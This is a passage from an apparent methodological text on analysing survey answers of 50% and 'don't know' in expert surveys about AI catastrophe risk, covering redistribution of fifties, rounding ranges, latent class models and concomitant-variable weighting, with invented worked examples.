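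Worst-case bounds don't help with the 85% of researchers who didn't take part. If their beliefs could be anything, the median could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, as in any survey that reaches less than half of the people it is about. AI Impacts relies on other evidence. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and only 10.3% of respondents called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest. Even if all of them had answered above the median, removing them would lower the median only to the answer at about the 45th percentile of the original responses. This is good evidence that enthusiasts didn't produce the result, but we can't tell from it how many of the other respondents were guessing.

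### Redistributing the excess fifties

An analyst can also estimate how many fifties there should have been and move the rest, rather than keeping or dropping them all. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues devised two procedures for surveys that used an empty box. Both estimate how many people would have answered 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, then move the excess fifties to other values so that the answers resemble those a scale would have collected. The researchers checked both procedures against some of their own earlier data, then applied them to experts' judgements about groundwater pollution and bioremediation (the use of living organisms to clean up pollution).

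The invented survey can show what a correction of this kind does, although the calculation below is a simplified version and not either of the two published procedures. In the Dutch experiment, about 30% of the fifties disappeared when people saw a line instead of an empty box. Applied to the 40 fifties here, that makes 12 of them excess and leaves 28. The result then depends on where the 12 go:

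| Treatment of the 12 excess fifties | Mean | Median | Share at or above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them at 50 | 18.3% | 5% | 44% |
| Spread them evenly from 0 to 100 | 18.3% | 5% | 44% |
| Spread them in the same proportions as the other answers | 15.6% | 5% | 40% |

Spreading the excess fifties evenly across the scale removes the spike from the chart but leaves the mean unchanged, because the spread also averages 50. This may better imitate the answers a scale would produce, if people with no idea mark an arbitrary point on it. Spreading the excess in proportion to the other answers lowers the mean, but assumes that people with no idea would have beliefs like those of their colleagues. Analysts make the same assumption when they drop don't-knows, and here it applies to 12 of the fifties.

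The estimate of the excess is also questionable. People with no idea can still mark the middle of a scale, so the method corrects only for the extra fifties that the empty box adds. In Gouret's summary of his stock-market data, at least 65% of the fifties were uninformative. If 65% of the 40 experts' fifties were too, about 26 would have to move, and the proportional rule would give a mean of 12.5%.

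Redistribution also works only on totals. An analyst can use it to estimate that 12 of the 40 fifties are excess, but not to identify which 12, so it can't show whether, for example, experts who gave sincere fifties had thought about the subject for longer.

### Replacing answers with ranges

Economists who think most answers of 50% are rounded replace each answer with a range that should contain the person's actual belief. Suppose one person believes they have a 40% chance of living past 75, another believes they have a 60% chance, and both round to 50%. Taken at face value, their answers would show identical expectations. A range of 25% to 75% for each would allow for the difference.

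*Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) bases the width of the range on the same person's answers to other questions in the Health and Retirement Study. Someone who answers 30 to one question and otherwise uses only multiples of ten probably rounds to the nearest ten, so their 50 becomes 45 to 55. If they had also answered 35 to a question, the method would assume rounding to the nearest five, and the 50 would become 47.5 to 52.5.

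Giustinelli and colleagues extended the method with data from seven waves of the study, averaging 107 answers per person. They found that about half the respondents gave finer answers in the tails of the scale (below 25 and above 75) than in the centre, while about 5% did the opposite. They therefore infer each person's rounding separately for the tails and the centre, and for each broad topic.

Someone might answer 5, 30, 60 and 85 to four questions about personal finances. The answers in the tails are multiples of five, so 5 becomes the range 2.5 to 7.5 and 85 becomes 82.5 to 87.5. The answers in the centre are all multiples of ten, so 30 becomes 25 to 35 and 60 becomes 55 to 65. The earlier method would have used the narrower ranges for all four answers because 5 and 85 are not multiples of ten.

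The new method is also more cautious, generally requiring at least two fine answers before it classifies someone as a fine rounder. A range that is too narrow may not contain the person's belief at all, which is worse than the loss of precision from a range that is too wide.

The error is more serious when a 50 means "no idea." If the person in the example has never thought about AI and answers 50 to a question on extinction, the method infers how finely they round from their answers to the financial questions and turns the 50 into a range of 45 to 55. But someone can know a lot about their own savings and nothing about extinction. Treating topics separately helps only if the survey asks several questions on each one.

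This problem probably affects many of the fifties in the Health and Retirement Study. No more than 4% of respondents in any wave used only 0, 50 and 100, yet about a quarter of the answers about share funds were 50. Most of these fifties must have come from people who gave finer answers to other questions, and Manski and Molinari's method assigns each of those fifties a range at most 10 points wide.

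Treating the centre of the scale separately identifies more of the coarse rounders. On general economic conditions, Giustinelli and colleagues classify about one respondent in eight as rounding to the nearest 50 in the centre. But they place 68% in classes where an answer of 50 represents a range of 45 to 55 or narrower. That 68% is probably lower among people who often answer 50, since they tend to round more coarsely.

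Gouret's 2016 results, from a different survey, suggest that such narrow ranges are often wrong. The table gives the smallest shares of grossly rounded answers consistent with his data. An answer counts as grossly rounded if it is at least 30 points from what the person's own range implied.

| Question | Fifties grossly rounded | Other multiples of ten grossly rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market | At least 64% | At least 10% |
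| Own income | At least 65% | At least 8% |
| Future Social Security benefits | At least 84% | At least 21% |

A range of 45 to 55 can't account for most of these answers of 50. A range of 25 to 35 can't account for every answer of 30 either, but the problem there is much smaller.

Kleinjans and van Soest (2010) reach a more favourable conclusion about the fifties in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*. They find that rounding can explain almost all the answers of 50 on three of the four questions they modelled. But under their definition, a rounded 50 can stand for a range as wide as 25 to 75, so this finding doesn't support replacing a 50 with a range of 45 to 55.

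In the invented survey, each expert answered only one question, so we can't infer how anyone rounded. We assume that an answer of 1 means anything from 0.5 to 1.5, a 5 means anything from 2.5 to 7.5, and a multiple of ten means anything within 5 points of it. The table shows how the mean changes depending on how we interpret the fifties and don't-knows.

| Reading of the doubtful answers | Lowest mean | Highest mean |
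|---|---|---|
| Each 50 means 45 to 55; drop the don't-knows | 15.3% | 21.4% |
| Each 50 means 0 to 100; drop the don't-knows | 5.3% | 31.4% |
| Each 50 and each don't-know means 0 to 100 | 4.8% | 38.3% |

Ordinary rounding leaves an uncertainty of about 6 points. If a 50 could mean anything from 0 to 100, the uncertainty grows to 26 points, and including the don't-knows raises it to more than 33. Manski and Molinari treat a missing answer as 0 to 100. The last row is slightly wider than the worst-case bounds because it also allows for rounding in the other answers.

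This method would be hard to apply to AI researchers. Giustinelli and colleagues find that people with more education and higher cognitive scores round their answers less, so the method would mostly assign researchers narrow ranges, including those who wrote 50 because they had no idea. A survey on AI also collects far fewer than 107 percentages from each person, and half of AI Impacts' respondents answered the timing questions in years rather than percentages.

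Treating each answer as a rounded range is more promising for low answers. People who round coarsely near 50% often use finer steps near 0, so a researcher who writes 1% may well mean something different from one who writes 5%. But the method would still count a 5% answer from someone with no idea as a belief between 2.5% and 7.5%.

Giustinelli and colleagues acknowledge their main assumption, that each respondent has a definite belief and rounds it. They consider the opposite extreme, a range of 0 to 100 for every answer, and note that it would remove all the information from the data. They recommend letting respondents answer with a range if they round because their knowledge is incomplete. For surveys that collected only single numbers, the analyst has to estimate how many of the fifties should be given the full range and how many a narrow one.

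## Latent class models of the respondents

A latent class model uses respondents' other answers to estimate how many 50% answers mean "no idea". Someone who answers 50% to questions about extinction, next year's inflation and an election abroad probably means "no idea" by at least one of those answers.

In the opening chapter of Hagenaars and McCutcheon's *Applied Latent Class Analysis* (2002), Leo Goodman traces latent class models back to 1884, when the philosopher C. S. Peirce used one to measure the success of predictions. No published study appears to have applied one to fifty-fifty answers in a survey on AI catastrophe, so this section borrows the method from other subjects. The numbers in the worked examples are invented.

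### The model

Suppose each respondent belongs to one of K unobserved classes. Class k makes up a share π_k of the respondents, and the shares add up to 1. On question j, a respondent can answer 50, give another number or tick "don't know", and every member of class k has the same probability ρ_jk(y) of giving answer y.

The model also assumes that answers are independent within a class. Once we know which class someone belongs to, their answer to one question tells us nothing more about their answer to the next. Statisticians call this *local independence*. It means we can multiply the probabilities of the separate answers. Since we don't know anyone's class, we do this for every class and add the results, weighted by class size:

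P(y₁, …, y_J) = Σ_k π_k × ρ_1k(y₁) × … × ρ_Jk(y_J).

Multiplying this quantity across all respondents gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole data set given particular shares and answer probabilities. The analyst looks for the values that maximize it.

The posterior class probability then follows from Bayes' rule:

P(class k | y₁, …, y_J) = π_k × ρ_1k(y₁) × … × ρ_Jk(y_J) / P(y₁, …, y_J).

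In this example, the form has no don't-know box and the respondents fall into two classes. A quarter of them have no opinion on anything in the survey and answer 50 to each question with probability 0.6. The rest answer deliberately and give 50 with probability 0.08. The table shows how likely each set of answers is to come from each class.

| Answers | From the no-opinion class | From the deliberate class | Posterior for no opinion |
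|---|---|---|---|
| One question: 50 | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.150 | 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.060 | 71% |
| Two questions: 50 and 50 | 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.090 | 0.75 × 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0048 | 95% |
| Two questions: 50, then another number | 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.060 | 0.75 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0552 | 52% |
| Two questions: two other numbers | 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.040 | 0.75 × 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.6348 | 6% |

One more question can substantially raise or lower the posterior probability that a respondent belongs to a given class. Someone who answers 50 on extinction and 20 on an unrelated question is about equally likely to be in either class.

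These posteriors depend heavily on the size of the no-opinion class. If the class made up 5% of respondents instead of 25%, someone who answered 50 once would have a 28% probability of belonging to it, and someone who answered 50 twice would have a 75% probability. An analyst therefore can't take a posterior from a survey of the general public and apply it to AI researchers.

The same formula can include a don't-know box as a third possible answer. If members of the no-opinion class tick it 30% of the time and deliberate respondents 2% of the time, a respondent who ticks it once has an 83% posterior probability of belonging to the no-opinion class. A 50 on one question and a don't-know on another raise that probability to 97%.

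### Why one question is not enough

In the example we knew the class sizes and answer probabilities. In a real survey the analyst has to estimate them, and one question doesn't contain enough information. With two classes and a single yes/no indicator ("answered 50" or "didn't"), there are three unknowns: the size of the no-opinion class and the probability of a 50 in each class. The data supply only one number, the share of respondents who answered 50. In the example it is 21%, and many combinations produce it:

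| Size of no-opinion class | Probability of 50 in that class | Probability of 50 in the other class | Share of fifties | Posterior after one 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.167 | 21% | 29% |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.08 | 21% | 71% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.02 | 21% | 95% |

A larger sample would measure the 21% more precisely but wouldn't help anyone choose between the rows. A model with this problem is *not identified*.

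Two questions help a little. They give four patterns of answers, whose shares add up to 1, so the data supply three independent numbers. But the model now has five unknowns, which are the size of the no-opinion class and the probability that each of the two classes answers 50 on each question. Even if the analyst assumes that each class's probability is the same for both questions, a no-opinion class of any size between about 8% and 47% fits the example perfectly.

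Three questions give eight possible answer patterns and therefore seven independent proportions. The model also has seven unknowns, which are one class size and three probabilities for each of the two classes. The third question helps because explanations that two questions can't separate predict different numbers of people who answer fifty to all three. Per 1,000 respondents, that number would be 64 if the no-opinion class were 15% of respondents, 54 if it were 25% and 46 if it were 40%.

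These differences are small. AI Impacts' general question had a sample of 1,321 people in 2023. In a survey of that size, the three figures would be 84, 72 and 61, and chance alone would typically move the middle one by about 8. With 200 experts, three questions would hardly distinguish a class of 15% from one of 40%. A survey team would need more questions or much clearer differences between the classes.

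Counting equations is also only a rough guide. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, describe a case that Goodman discovered, with three classes and four yes/no questions. The model has 14 unknowns and the data supply 15 numbers, but the possible answer distributions fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many combinations of the unknowns fit the same data.

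Allman and colleagues build on a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved for tables of three variables. For many latent class models, it guarantees a unique solution, apart from a few exceptional values of the unknowns. One exception occurs when both classes are equally likely to answer 50 on one of three questions. That question then doesn't help to separate the classes, leaving the analyst with only two useful questions.

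### Estimating the classes step by step

If we knew who belonged to which class, we could count the fifties in each. If we knew the answer probabilities, we could work out who probably belonged where. The usual way to find both is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between the two calculations:

1. Start with a guess for the class sizes and answer probabilities.
2. Use the guess to calculate every respondent's posterior class probabilities.
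3. Calculate new class sizes and answer probabilities, dividing each respondent between the classes according to the posteriors. Someone with a posterior of 0.9 for no opinion counts as nine tenths of a person in that class and one tenth in the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

No round can lower the likelihood. Suppose 1,000 people answer three questions, and 54 give three fifties, 121 give two, 225 give one and 600 give none. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that each class has the same probability of a 50 on all three questions. A starting guess of two equal classes with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 gives these results:

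| Round | Size of no-opinion class | Probability of 50 in that class | Probability of 50 in the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 39.1% | 0.446 | 0.058 |
| 2 | 38.1% | 0.468 | 0.051 |
| Final | 24.9% | 0.599 | 0.080 |

The algorithm moves slowly after the first round, so an analyst who stopped it early would report far too many people without an opinion.

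The result also depends on the starting guess. If both classes start with the same probabilities, every respondent gets the same posterior and the algorithm never separates the classes. From other guesses, the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than all those near it but isn't the best overall. In *Polytomous Variable Latent Class Analysis*, the manual for a free software package, Linzer and Lewis strongly advise running the algorithm several times from random starting points, and warn that the problem gets worse with more classes.

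Starting with 0.1 and 0.5 instead of 0.5 and 0.1 gives the same solution with the classes in the opposite order. The likelihood is identical, so it provides no basis for labeling either class the no-opinion class.

### Which answers to use

The no-opinion class should be much more likely than other respondents to give the answers the analyst chooses as indicators. Several come from earlier sections:

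- *Fifties on unrelated questions.* Someone who sincerely gives AI catastrophe a 50% chance has no particular reason to give the same answer on an election or a drug trial. But a person can know nothing about AI and a lot about elections.
- *Don't-knows and skipped questions.* These also pick up people who think nobody can know, and people in a hurry.
- *Incoherent horizons.* AI Impacts deleted timing answers that gave 20 years a lower probability than 10, but for a latent class model such answers are evidence of confusion, so the analyst should keep a record of them.
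- *The width of a stated range.* This is the only indicator on the list that can identify someone with no idea who wrote 5.

*A probabilistic tree model to analyze fuzzy rating data* (Calcagnì and Lombardi, 2022) gives some support for using ranges. Respondents mark an answer on a scale and then mark how far it extends to either side. The model treats the width of this range as a sign of how hard the person found it to decide. But that interpretation is an assumption of the model, and Calcagnì and Lombardi tried the model on only 69 young drivers who rated their own recklessness.

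An interviewer could also record whether someone gave a number only after a follow-up. In *The Effect of Probing “Don’t Know” Responses on Measurement Quality*, Kuha, Butt and colleagues (2017) propose a latent variable model that separates the effect of the follow-up from real differences between the people who need one and those who don't.

An analyst shouldn't count the same behaviour twice. For example, if a person answers 50 for both 10 and 100 years, the analyst shouldn't count both fifties and then add "gave the same answer for both horizons" as a third indicator. The third follows from the other two, so it isn't independent of them within any class.

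### When answers are not independent

Questions about related outcomes also break local independence. Suppose a survey asks about extinction from AI and then about extinction from losing control of AI. A researcher who has thought hard and believes the first has a 50% chance may well believe the same of the second, because they expect extinction to happen mainly through loss of control.

In the two-class example, the probability that a deliberate respondent answers 50 twice was 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. If half of the deliberate respondents who answer 50 to one question also answer 50 to the other, the probability is actually 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04. The posterior probability that someone who answers 50 twice has no opinion is then 75%, but a model that assumes independence still gives 95%. Such a model overstates the chance that people like Irving, who have a considered view and express it consistently,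 have no opinion.

An analyst can check whether the classes account for the association between two questions by comparing the number of people who gave each combination of answers with the number the model predicts. Large differences mean that the classes don't account for it. The check doesn't work with two classes and three yes/no questions, because the model has seven unknowns and the data provide only seven independent proportions to estimate them from. Adding a fourth yes/no question makes the check possible, because the model then has nine unknowns and the data provide 15 proportions.

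If answers to different questions are still correlated within a class, one remedy is to choose unrelated questions. Adding classes can also improve the fit, but a new class may reflect only the similar wording of two questions.

### How many classes?

The likelihood can only rise or stay the same when the analyst adds a class, so the best fit alone is a poor guide. The most common criterion is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges for every additional unknown:

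BIC = −2 × (log-likelihood) + p × ln(n),

where p is the number of unknowns and n the number of respondents. Lower values are better. Linzer and Lewis include data from seven pathologists who judged whether 118 tissue slides showed cancer. Here the classes consist of slides instead of people. The log-likelihoods in the manual give a BIC of 706 for two classes, 697 for three and 726 for four. The fourth class improves the fit slightly, but not by enough to pay for its eight extra unknowns, so BIC favours three.

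Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, applied latent class analysis to a Pew Research Center survey of American adults from August 2024. They used 5,255 people's answers to nine questions, none of which asked for a probability of catastrophe. Six asked how concerned people were about harms such as biased decisions, impersonation and job losses. The other three asked whether people were more excited or concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether its regulation went too far or not far enough.

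Rafe and colleagues tried models with one to seven classes, and the BIC fell with each added class, from 114,064 to 97,584. By that criterion alone, they should have chosen seven or more. They chose four because the improvements became smaller after that, and because one class in the five-class model contained only 1.5% of the sample, below their minimum of 5%, a common convention.

A minimum class size could defeat the purpose of a study of fifties. If 3% of AI researchers have no idea and write 50, they would form a class below the limit, and the analyst would merge them with people who have a view. Yet they would raise the mean by about a percentage point if everyone else averaged 15%. Small classes are harder to estimate, but size isn't a good reason to reject a class that theory predicts.

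### A class has no label

A latent class model groups respondents with similar answer probabilities, and analysts then name the groups. A class whose members often answer 50 might contain people with no opinion, people who apply the principle of indifference to every question, or cautious people who answer 50 to avoid revealing their opinions.

The names of the four classes in Rafe and colleagues' study show how much interpretation a name can add to the answers. Members of three classes mostly chose "somewhat concerned", "very concerned" or "extremely concerned" on all six questions about harms. Rafe and colleagues call these classes Moderate Skeptics (17.5%), Concerned Pragmatists (42.8%) and Extreme Alarm (29.1%). The classes may reflect different views of AI, but they may also partly reflect how readily people choose strong words. Local independence failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions,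 which Rafe and colleagues connect with the questions' shared answer scales. They argue that the pattern is easy to interpret and doesn't invalidate the classes.

They call the fourth class (10.6%) AI Ambivalent and write that the name reflects "genuine uncertainty rather than low engagement". Its answers on the harms were more spread out than those of the other classes. But 38% of its members trusted AI with important decisions, the largest share of any class, and 44% were more excited than concerned, so one could as easily call them relaxed about AI.

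The study's treatment of "not sure" is more useful here. For the questions on trust and regulation, Rafe and colleagues coded it as the middle of three answers, for example between trust and distrust. Averaging the answers would have treated "not sure" as a moderate opinion. But their model gives each answer its own probability in each class, so the order of the answers does not affect the classes and "not sure" remains a separate response. About 35% of the Moderate Skeptics were unsure on each of the two questions.

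Rafe and colleagues found no class of people who were unsure about everything, though such a class would have been hard to find because only two questions let respondents say they were unsure. They also removed the 155 people (3% of the original sample) who had skipped any of the nine questions. This was harmless for their purposes, but it would remove some of the people of most interest to a study of non-answers.

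Researchers can seldom check what a class contains, but Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau (2008) could in *Good item or bad—can latent class analysis tell?* They asked University of Maryland graduates three questions, one of them deliberately vague, about whether they had ever received a D or an F, the two lowest grades. They then checked the answers against university records to see who had told the truth.

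| Question | Denied a bad grade, according to records | Denied a bad grade, according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ever received a D or F | 26% | 2% |
| Ever received an "unsatisfactory or failing" grade (vague) | 59% | 45% |
| Worst grade received | 25% | 1% |

The percentages refer to people who had received a bad grade. The model correctly identified the vague question as the worst, but it missed nearly all the false answers to the other two. This is probably because people who hid a bad grade on one question also hid it on the others. Their answers looked the same as those of people with good grades, so the model put them in that class.

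According to the records, 60% of the 954 graduates had received a D or an F. Kreuter and colleagues report that the model estimated 55%, closer to the truth than any single question, but this figure doesn't fit their own table. Given the model's error rates, 55% would imply that about 55% of graduates reported a bad grade on the first question, but only 45.5% did. An estimate of 45% reproduces the results for all three questions. The 55% is probably the size of the class without bad grades, which is easy to confuse with the other because the model doesn't label its classes. If so, the model did no better than the two clear questions.

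The same thing could happen with AI researchers who have no idea and write 5 on every question about unlikely events. The model would count their answers as deliberate and underestimate how many researchers had no opinion.

### Models with a built-in "don't know"

The analyst can decide in advance what a class should look like, instead of naming the classes afterwards. Feick did this for don't-know answers in *Latent Class Analysis of Survey Questions That Include Don't Know Responses* (1989), which allows for four reasons for such an answer: the person may have no attitude, be torn between the two sides, have a position close to the dividing line between yes and no, or have misunderstood the question.

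Feick used a Pittsburgh-area mail survey about trade-offs between the environment and the economy. A model with a separate class for don't-knows fitted very well. People with real attitudes followed a modified Guttman scale, which orders questions by how hard they are to agree with, so that anyone who agrees with one question should also agree with the easier ones. A survey on AI catastrophe could impose a similar order. Respondents in the deliberate class would have to give a probability for 100 years at least as high as for 10 years, and a probability for any catastrophe at least as high as for extinction.

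Another family of models works with a single question, which seems impossible after the example above. *CUB models* (2016) describes an answer on a rating scale as a mixture of *feeling*, the person's actual view, and *uncertainty*, which covers laziness, trouble understanding the question and ignorance of the subject. For a scale with m answers, the probability of answer r is

P(r) = π × b_r + (1 − π) / m.

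Here b_r comes from a binomial distribution, which has a single peak, and the uncertain part spreads evenly over all m answers. The model works even with a single question because it fixes the shapes of both parts in advance.

An even spread doesn't describe people who write 50 when they have no idea. *A Model-Based Fuzzy Analysis of Questionnaires* (2019) includes an extension for this, the *shelter effect*, which adds a third part for people who take refuge in one particular answer c:

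P(r) = π₁ × b_r + π₂ / m + δ (the last term only if r = c).

The three weights π₁, π₂ and δ add up to 1. In an invented survey with seven ranges, where the middle one is "roughly a coin flip", 70% of the weight goes to actual views, 10% to the even spread and 20% to the shelter. If most people think a catastrophe unlikely, a binomial distribution might put 4% of actual views in the middle range. The middle range then gets 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.1 / 7 + 0.2, or about 24%, of all answers, and the shelter accounts for more than four fifths of that share.

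But that result depends on assuming a single peak. If a second group of researchers sincerely believes the probability is about 50%, a distribution with one peak near 5% can't represent them, and the model counts them as sheltering. In surveys on AI catastrophe, analysts would often want to distinguish these sincere answers from sheltering.

*Hierarchical Marginal Models with Latent Uncertainty* (Colombi, Giordano and colleagues, 2019) allows a respondent to be certain on one question and uncertain on another. Each question has its own hidden variable, which is either "aware" or "uncertain", so two questions give four classes and three give eight. Each class has a fixed meaning, such as "aware on timelines, uncertain on extinction". This suits AI researchers, many of whom presumably have views on technical progress but not on human extinction.

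In this model an uncertain answer is independent of all the person's other answers, but aware answers can be related to each other, so the model can allow for a pessimist who sincerely gives 50% to both extinction and loss of control. The analyst chooses the distribution of uncertain answers, which can be flat, peaked in the middle or peaked at both ends.

For two questions, this flexibility leaves the full model with three more unknowns than the data can determine, so the analyst has to restrict how aware answers relate to each other. Colombi and colleagues criticise other mixture models because analysts must interpret the classes subjectively. Their own classes have fixed meanings only because the model defines an uncertain answer as one that follows the chosen distribution and is unrelated to the other answers. An answer that reflects an unusual but considered view on one question may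 also fit that definition.

### From posteriors to a group estimate

Return to the invented survey of 200 experts from the previous section, in which 180 gave a number and 40 of those answered 50. Suppose it also asked an unrelated question, and the class sizes and answer probabilities are those of the two-class example. (Two questions can't establish these, so assume that they come from a longer version of the survey.)

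Of the 40 experts who answered 50 on catastrophe, 18 also answered 50 on the unrelated question, so each of them has a 95% posterior probability of having no opinion. For the other 22, this probability is 52%. Among the 140 experts who gave another number on catastrophe, it is 52% for the 20 who answered 50 on the unrelated question and 6% for the other 120. We assume that these last two groups gave the same average probability of catastrophe, 9.3%.

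To estimate the mean among people who have a view, the analyst can weight each answer by the probability that the person has one:

mean = Σ (1 − p_i) × x_i / Σ (1 − p_i),

where x_i is the person's answer and p_i their posterior for no opinion. An expert with a posterior of 95% counts as a twentieth of a person. The alternative is hard exclusion, which removes everyone above a cutoff and keeps everyone else in full.

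| Treatment | Fifties that count | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 40 | 18.3% |
| Exclude anyone above 80% | 22 | 14.8% |
| Weight by the probability of having a view | 11.5 | 12.8% |
| Exclude anyone above 50% | 0 | 9.3% |

Hard exclusion makes the mean depend on an arbitrary cutoff. Lowering the cutoff from 80% to 50% removes 22 experts whose answers of 50 are almost as likely to be deliberate as not, and reduces the mean by more than five points. Colombi and colleagues similarly object to screening out unreliable respondents, because the results may depend strongly on the index used to identify them.

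Multiple imputation is similar to weighting. The analyst randomly assigns each expert to a class using that expert's posterior probabilities, calculates the mean answer among those classed as having a view, and repeats this many times. The results again average about 12.8%. In this example most draws fall between 11% and 14.5%, a spread that comes from not knowing which class each expert belongs to. A full analysis would also vary the estimated class sizes and answer probabilities, and allow for chance in who took part.

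Assigning everyone to their most probable class also makes the classes look more alike than they are, because some people are put in the wrong one. Rafe and colleagues corrected for this when they compared their classes' views on driving safety. Their method estimates how often people from each class are assigned to another, then uses those rates to estimate the true class averages. Without the correction, the differences between classes were up to 0.064 points smaller on the survey's scales.

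That correction works only if the outcome isn't used to form the classes, so Rafe and colleagues left the driving questions out of the model. In a survey on catastrophe, the 50 is both the outcome and one of the indicators. The analyst could form the classes from other questions alone, but would then ignore the evidence in the 50.

Weighting also depends on an assumption about the people with no opinion who wrote a number other than 50. The model in this example uses only whether an answer is 50, so it gives a 5 and a 90 the same weight. If people with no opinion rarely write 90, the high answers should get more weight, and the true mean among people with an opinion is higher than 12.8%.

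A more basic objection to all of these treatments except keeping everyone is that removing people who are unsure makes a field look surer than it is. A headline of "12.8%" suggests that 200 experts answered and had a view. By the model's estimate, about 46 of the 180 who gave a number had no view. If the 20 who answered "don't know" had none either, that makes a third of the sample.

Dropping respondents who have no view is misleading, but so is counting them at 50%, because that treats their lack of a view as concern about catastrophe. The analyst can avoid both errors by publishing the mean estimate among experts with a view (12.8%) alongside the estimated share of experts who have none (33%).

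## Predicting class membership from respondent characteristics

In the two-class example, a respondent who gave a single answer of 50 had a 71% posterior probability of having no opinion, whether they had studied AI risk for years or had barely heard of it. Many surveys record how familiar respondents are with the subject. AI Impacts, for example, asks researchers how much they have thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. A characteristic that helps predict which class a respondent belongs to is called a concomitant variable.

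### The concomitant-variable model

The model lets the class shares depend on a characteristic x, but keeps the answer probabilities within each class the same for everyone. With two classes, the share of people with characteristic x who have no opinion is

π(x) = exp(a + bx) / (1 + exp(a + bx)).

This is a logistic curve, which stays between 0 and 1. Its level is set by a, and b sets how steeply it rises or falls. The odds of having no opinion are the probability of having no opinion divided by the probability of having an opinion, so a 40% probability means odds of 2 to 3. Raising x by one multiplies these odds by exp(b). With more than two classes, one class serves as the reference and each of the others gets its own a and b.

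*Use of Categorical and Continuous Covariates in Latent Class Analysis* (2002), a chapter that builds on Dayton and Macready's 1988 work, explains that a straight line is unsuitable because the model predicts a probability. A line that predicts 40% for people at point 1 of a scale and 10% at point 3 would predict −5% at point 4.

The chapter also distinguishes continuous characteristics from those that sort people into groups. With groups, the analyst can estimate a separate class share for each one without a curve. AI Impacts' question about thought has five levels, so this would take five unknowns, while the logistic curve takes two. If the curve started at 40% for the lowest level and ended at 10% for the highest, it would give 30%, 21% and 15% for the levels in between. The curve would be wrong if, for example, people in the middle were the most likely to have no opinion.

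The posterior follows from Bayes' rule as before, with π(x) in place of the overall class share.

### Grades and cheating

Linzer and Lewis illustrate the model with data from a 1998 book by Dayton, in which 319 undergraduates said whether they had ever lied to avoid an exam, lied to avoid handing in a paper on time, copied from a neighbour during an exam, or bought a paper or obtained an exam in advance. The model has two classes, "cheaters" and "non-cheaters", and the concomitant variable is the student's grade average, in five groups from 2.99 or less up to 3.76–4.00. Students with lower grades were more likely to be in the cheater class.

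Adding the grade average raises the log-likelihood from −440.0 to −429.6 and adds one unknown to the model. That gain of 10.4 is well above the roughly 2.9 the BIC requires for each extra unknown. It is slightly overstated, because the second model omits four students who reported no cheating and had no recorded grades. But if most students reported no cheating, those four account for less than 3 points of the gain.

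In this model, a student who admits to copying once is more likely to count as a cheater if their grades are poor than if they are good.

### The same answer with different weights

The same thing happens with answers of 50. Suppose that in an invented expert survey, half the respondents have thought little about AI risk and half have thought a lot. In the first group 40% have no opinion, compared with 10% in the second, so 25% of all respondents have no opinion, as before. As in the earlier example, people with no opinion answer 50 with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.08.

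| Answers | Posterior for no opinion, thought little | Thought a lot | Ignoring thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question: 50 | 83% | 45% | 71% |
| One question: another number | 22% | 5% | 13% |
| Two questions: 50 and 50 | 97% | 86% | 95% |
| Two questions: 50, then another number | 68% | 27% | 52% |

An answer of 50 multiplies the odds that a respondent has no opinion by 0.6 / 0.08 = 7.5 in both groups, but the groups start from different odds. The odds rise from 2:3 to 5:1 for those who have thought little, and from 1:9 to 5:6 for those who have thought a lot. Doctors reason the same way when they take a positive test result more seriously in a patient from a high-risk group.

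If the analyst weights each answer by the probability that the respondent has a view, an answer of 50% gets a weight of one sixth from someone who has thought little and more than one half from someone who has thought a lot.

Giving less weight to fifties from people who have thought little about AI is right if the aim is to estimate an average among people with a view and the model's assumptions hold. About 83 of every 100 fifties from this group would come from people with no opinion, so giving all fifties the same weight would count too many of them. The weighting is harder to defend as a judgement about an individual, since someone who has thought about AI for one afternoon and sincerely concluded that the risk is 50% gets little weight because of how other people in the group answer.

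The choice of characteristic matters too. Few people would object to using how much respondents have thought or read about the subject, which bears directly on whether they have a view. Gender or nationality might predict the class just as well, but a survey that discounted women's answers would rightly lose its respondents' trust. Weighting by thought isn't neutral either, since it would tend to raise the average. According to AI Impacts, researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give somewhat higher probabilities than the rest. Sceptics could fairly object that people who worry about AI are the most likely to spend time thinking about it.

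The effect on the average may be small, though. In the invented survey of 200 experts, 140 gave a number other than 50. The 60 of them who had thought little about AI risk averaged 5%, and the other 80 averaged 12.5%. Suppose 26 of the 40 fifties came from people who had thought little about AI risk and 14 from the rest. The mean for this one question is then 13.2% if the weights take into account how much each expert had thought about AI risk, and 12.8% if they don't. An analyst can easily report both, because Linzer and Lewis's software calculates posteriors either from a person's own characteristics or from the population average.

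### Estimating in one, two or three steps

The model can be estimated in one step by choosing the class shares, the answer probabilities, a and b together to maximise the likelihood. This makes the best use of the data if the model is right, but adding or removing a characteristic also changes the estimated answer probabilities, and so changes what the classes mean. An analyst who first predicts membership of the "no opinion" class from thought and then adds professional field may find that the class now represents a different group of people.

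Many researchers first fit a latent class model without respondent characteristics, then assign each respondent to the most likely class, and finally run an ordinary regression with the assigned class as the outcome. The regression treats every assignment as correct, although some are wrong.

Suppose the invented survey asks three questions. Someone who answers 50 to at least two of them is more likely than not to have no opinion, so the analyst assigns that person to the no-opinion class. This rule identifies only 65% of the people with no opinion and wrongly includes 2% of the people who have one. The table shows what the analyst would then find, on average, in each group.

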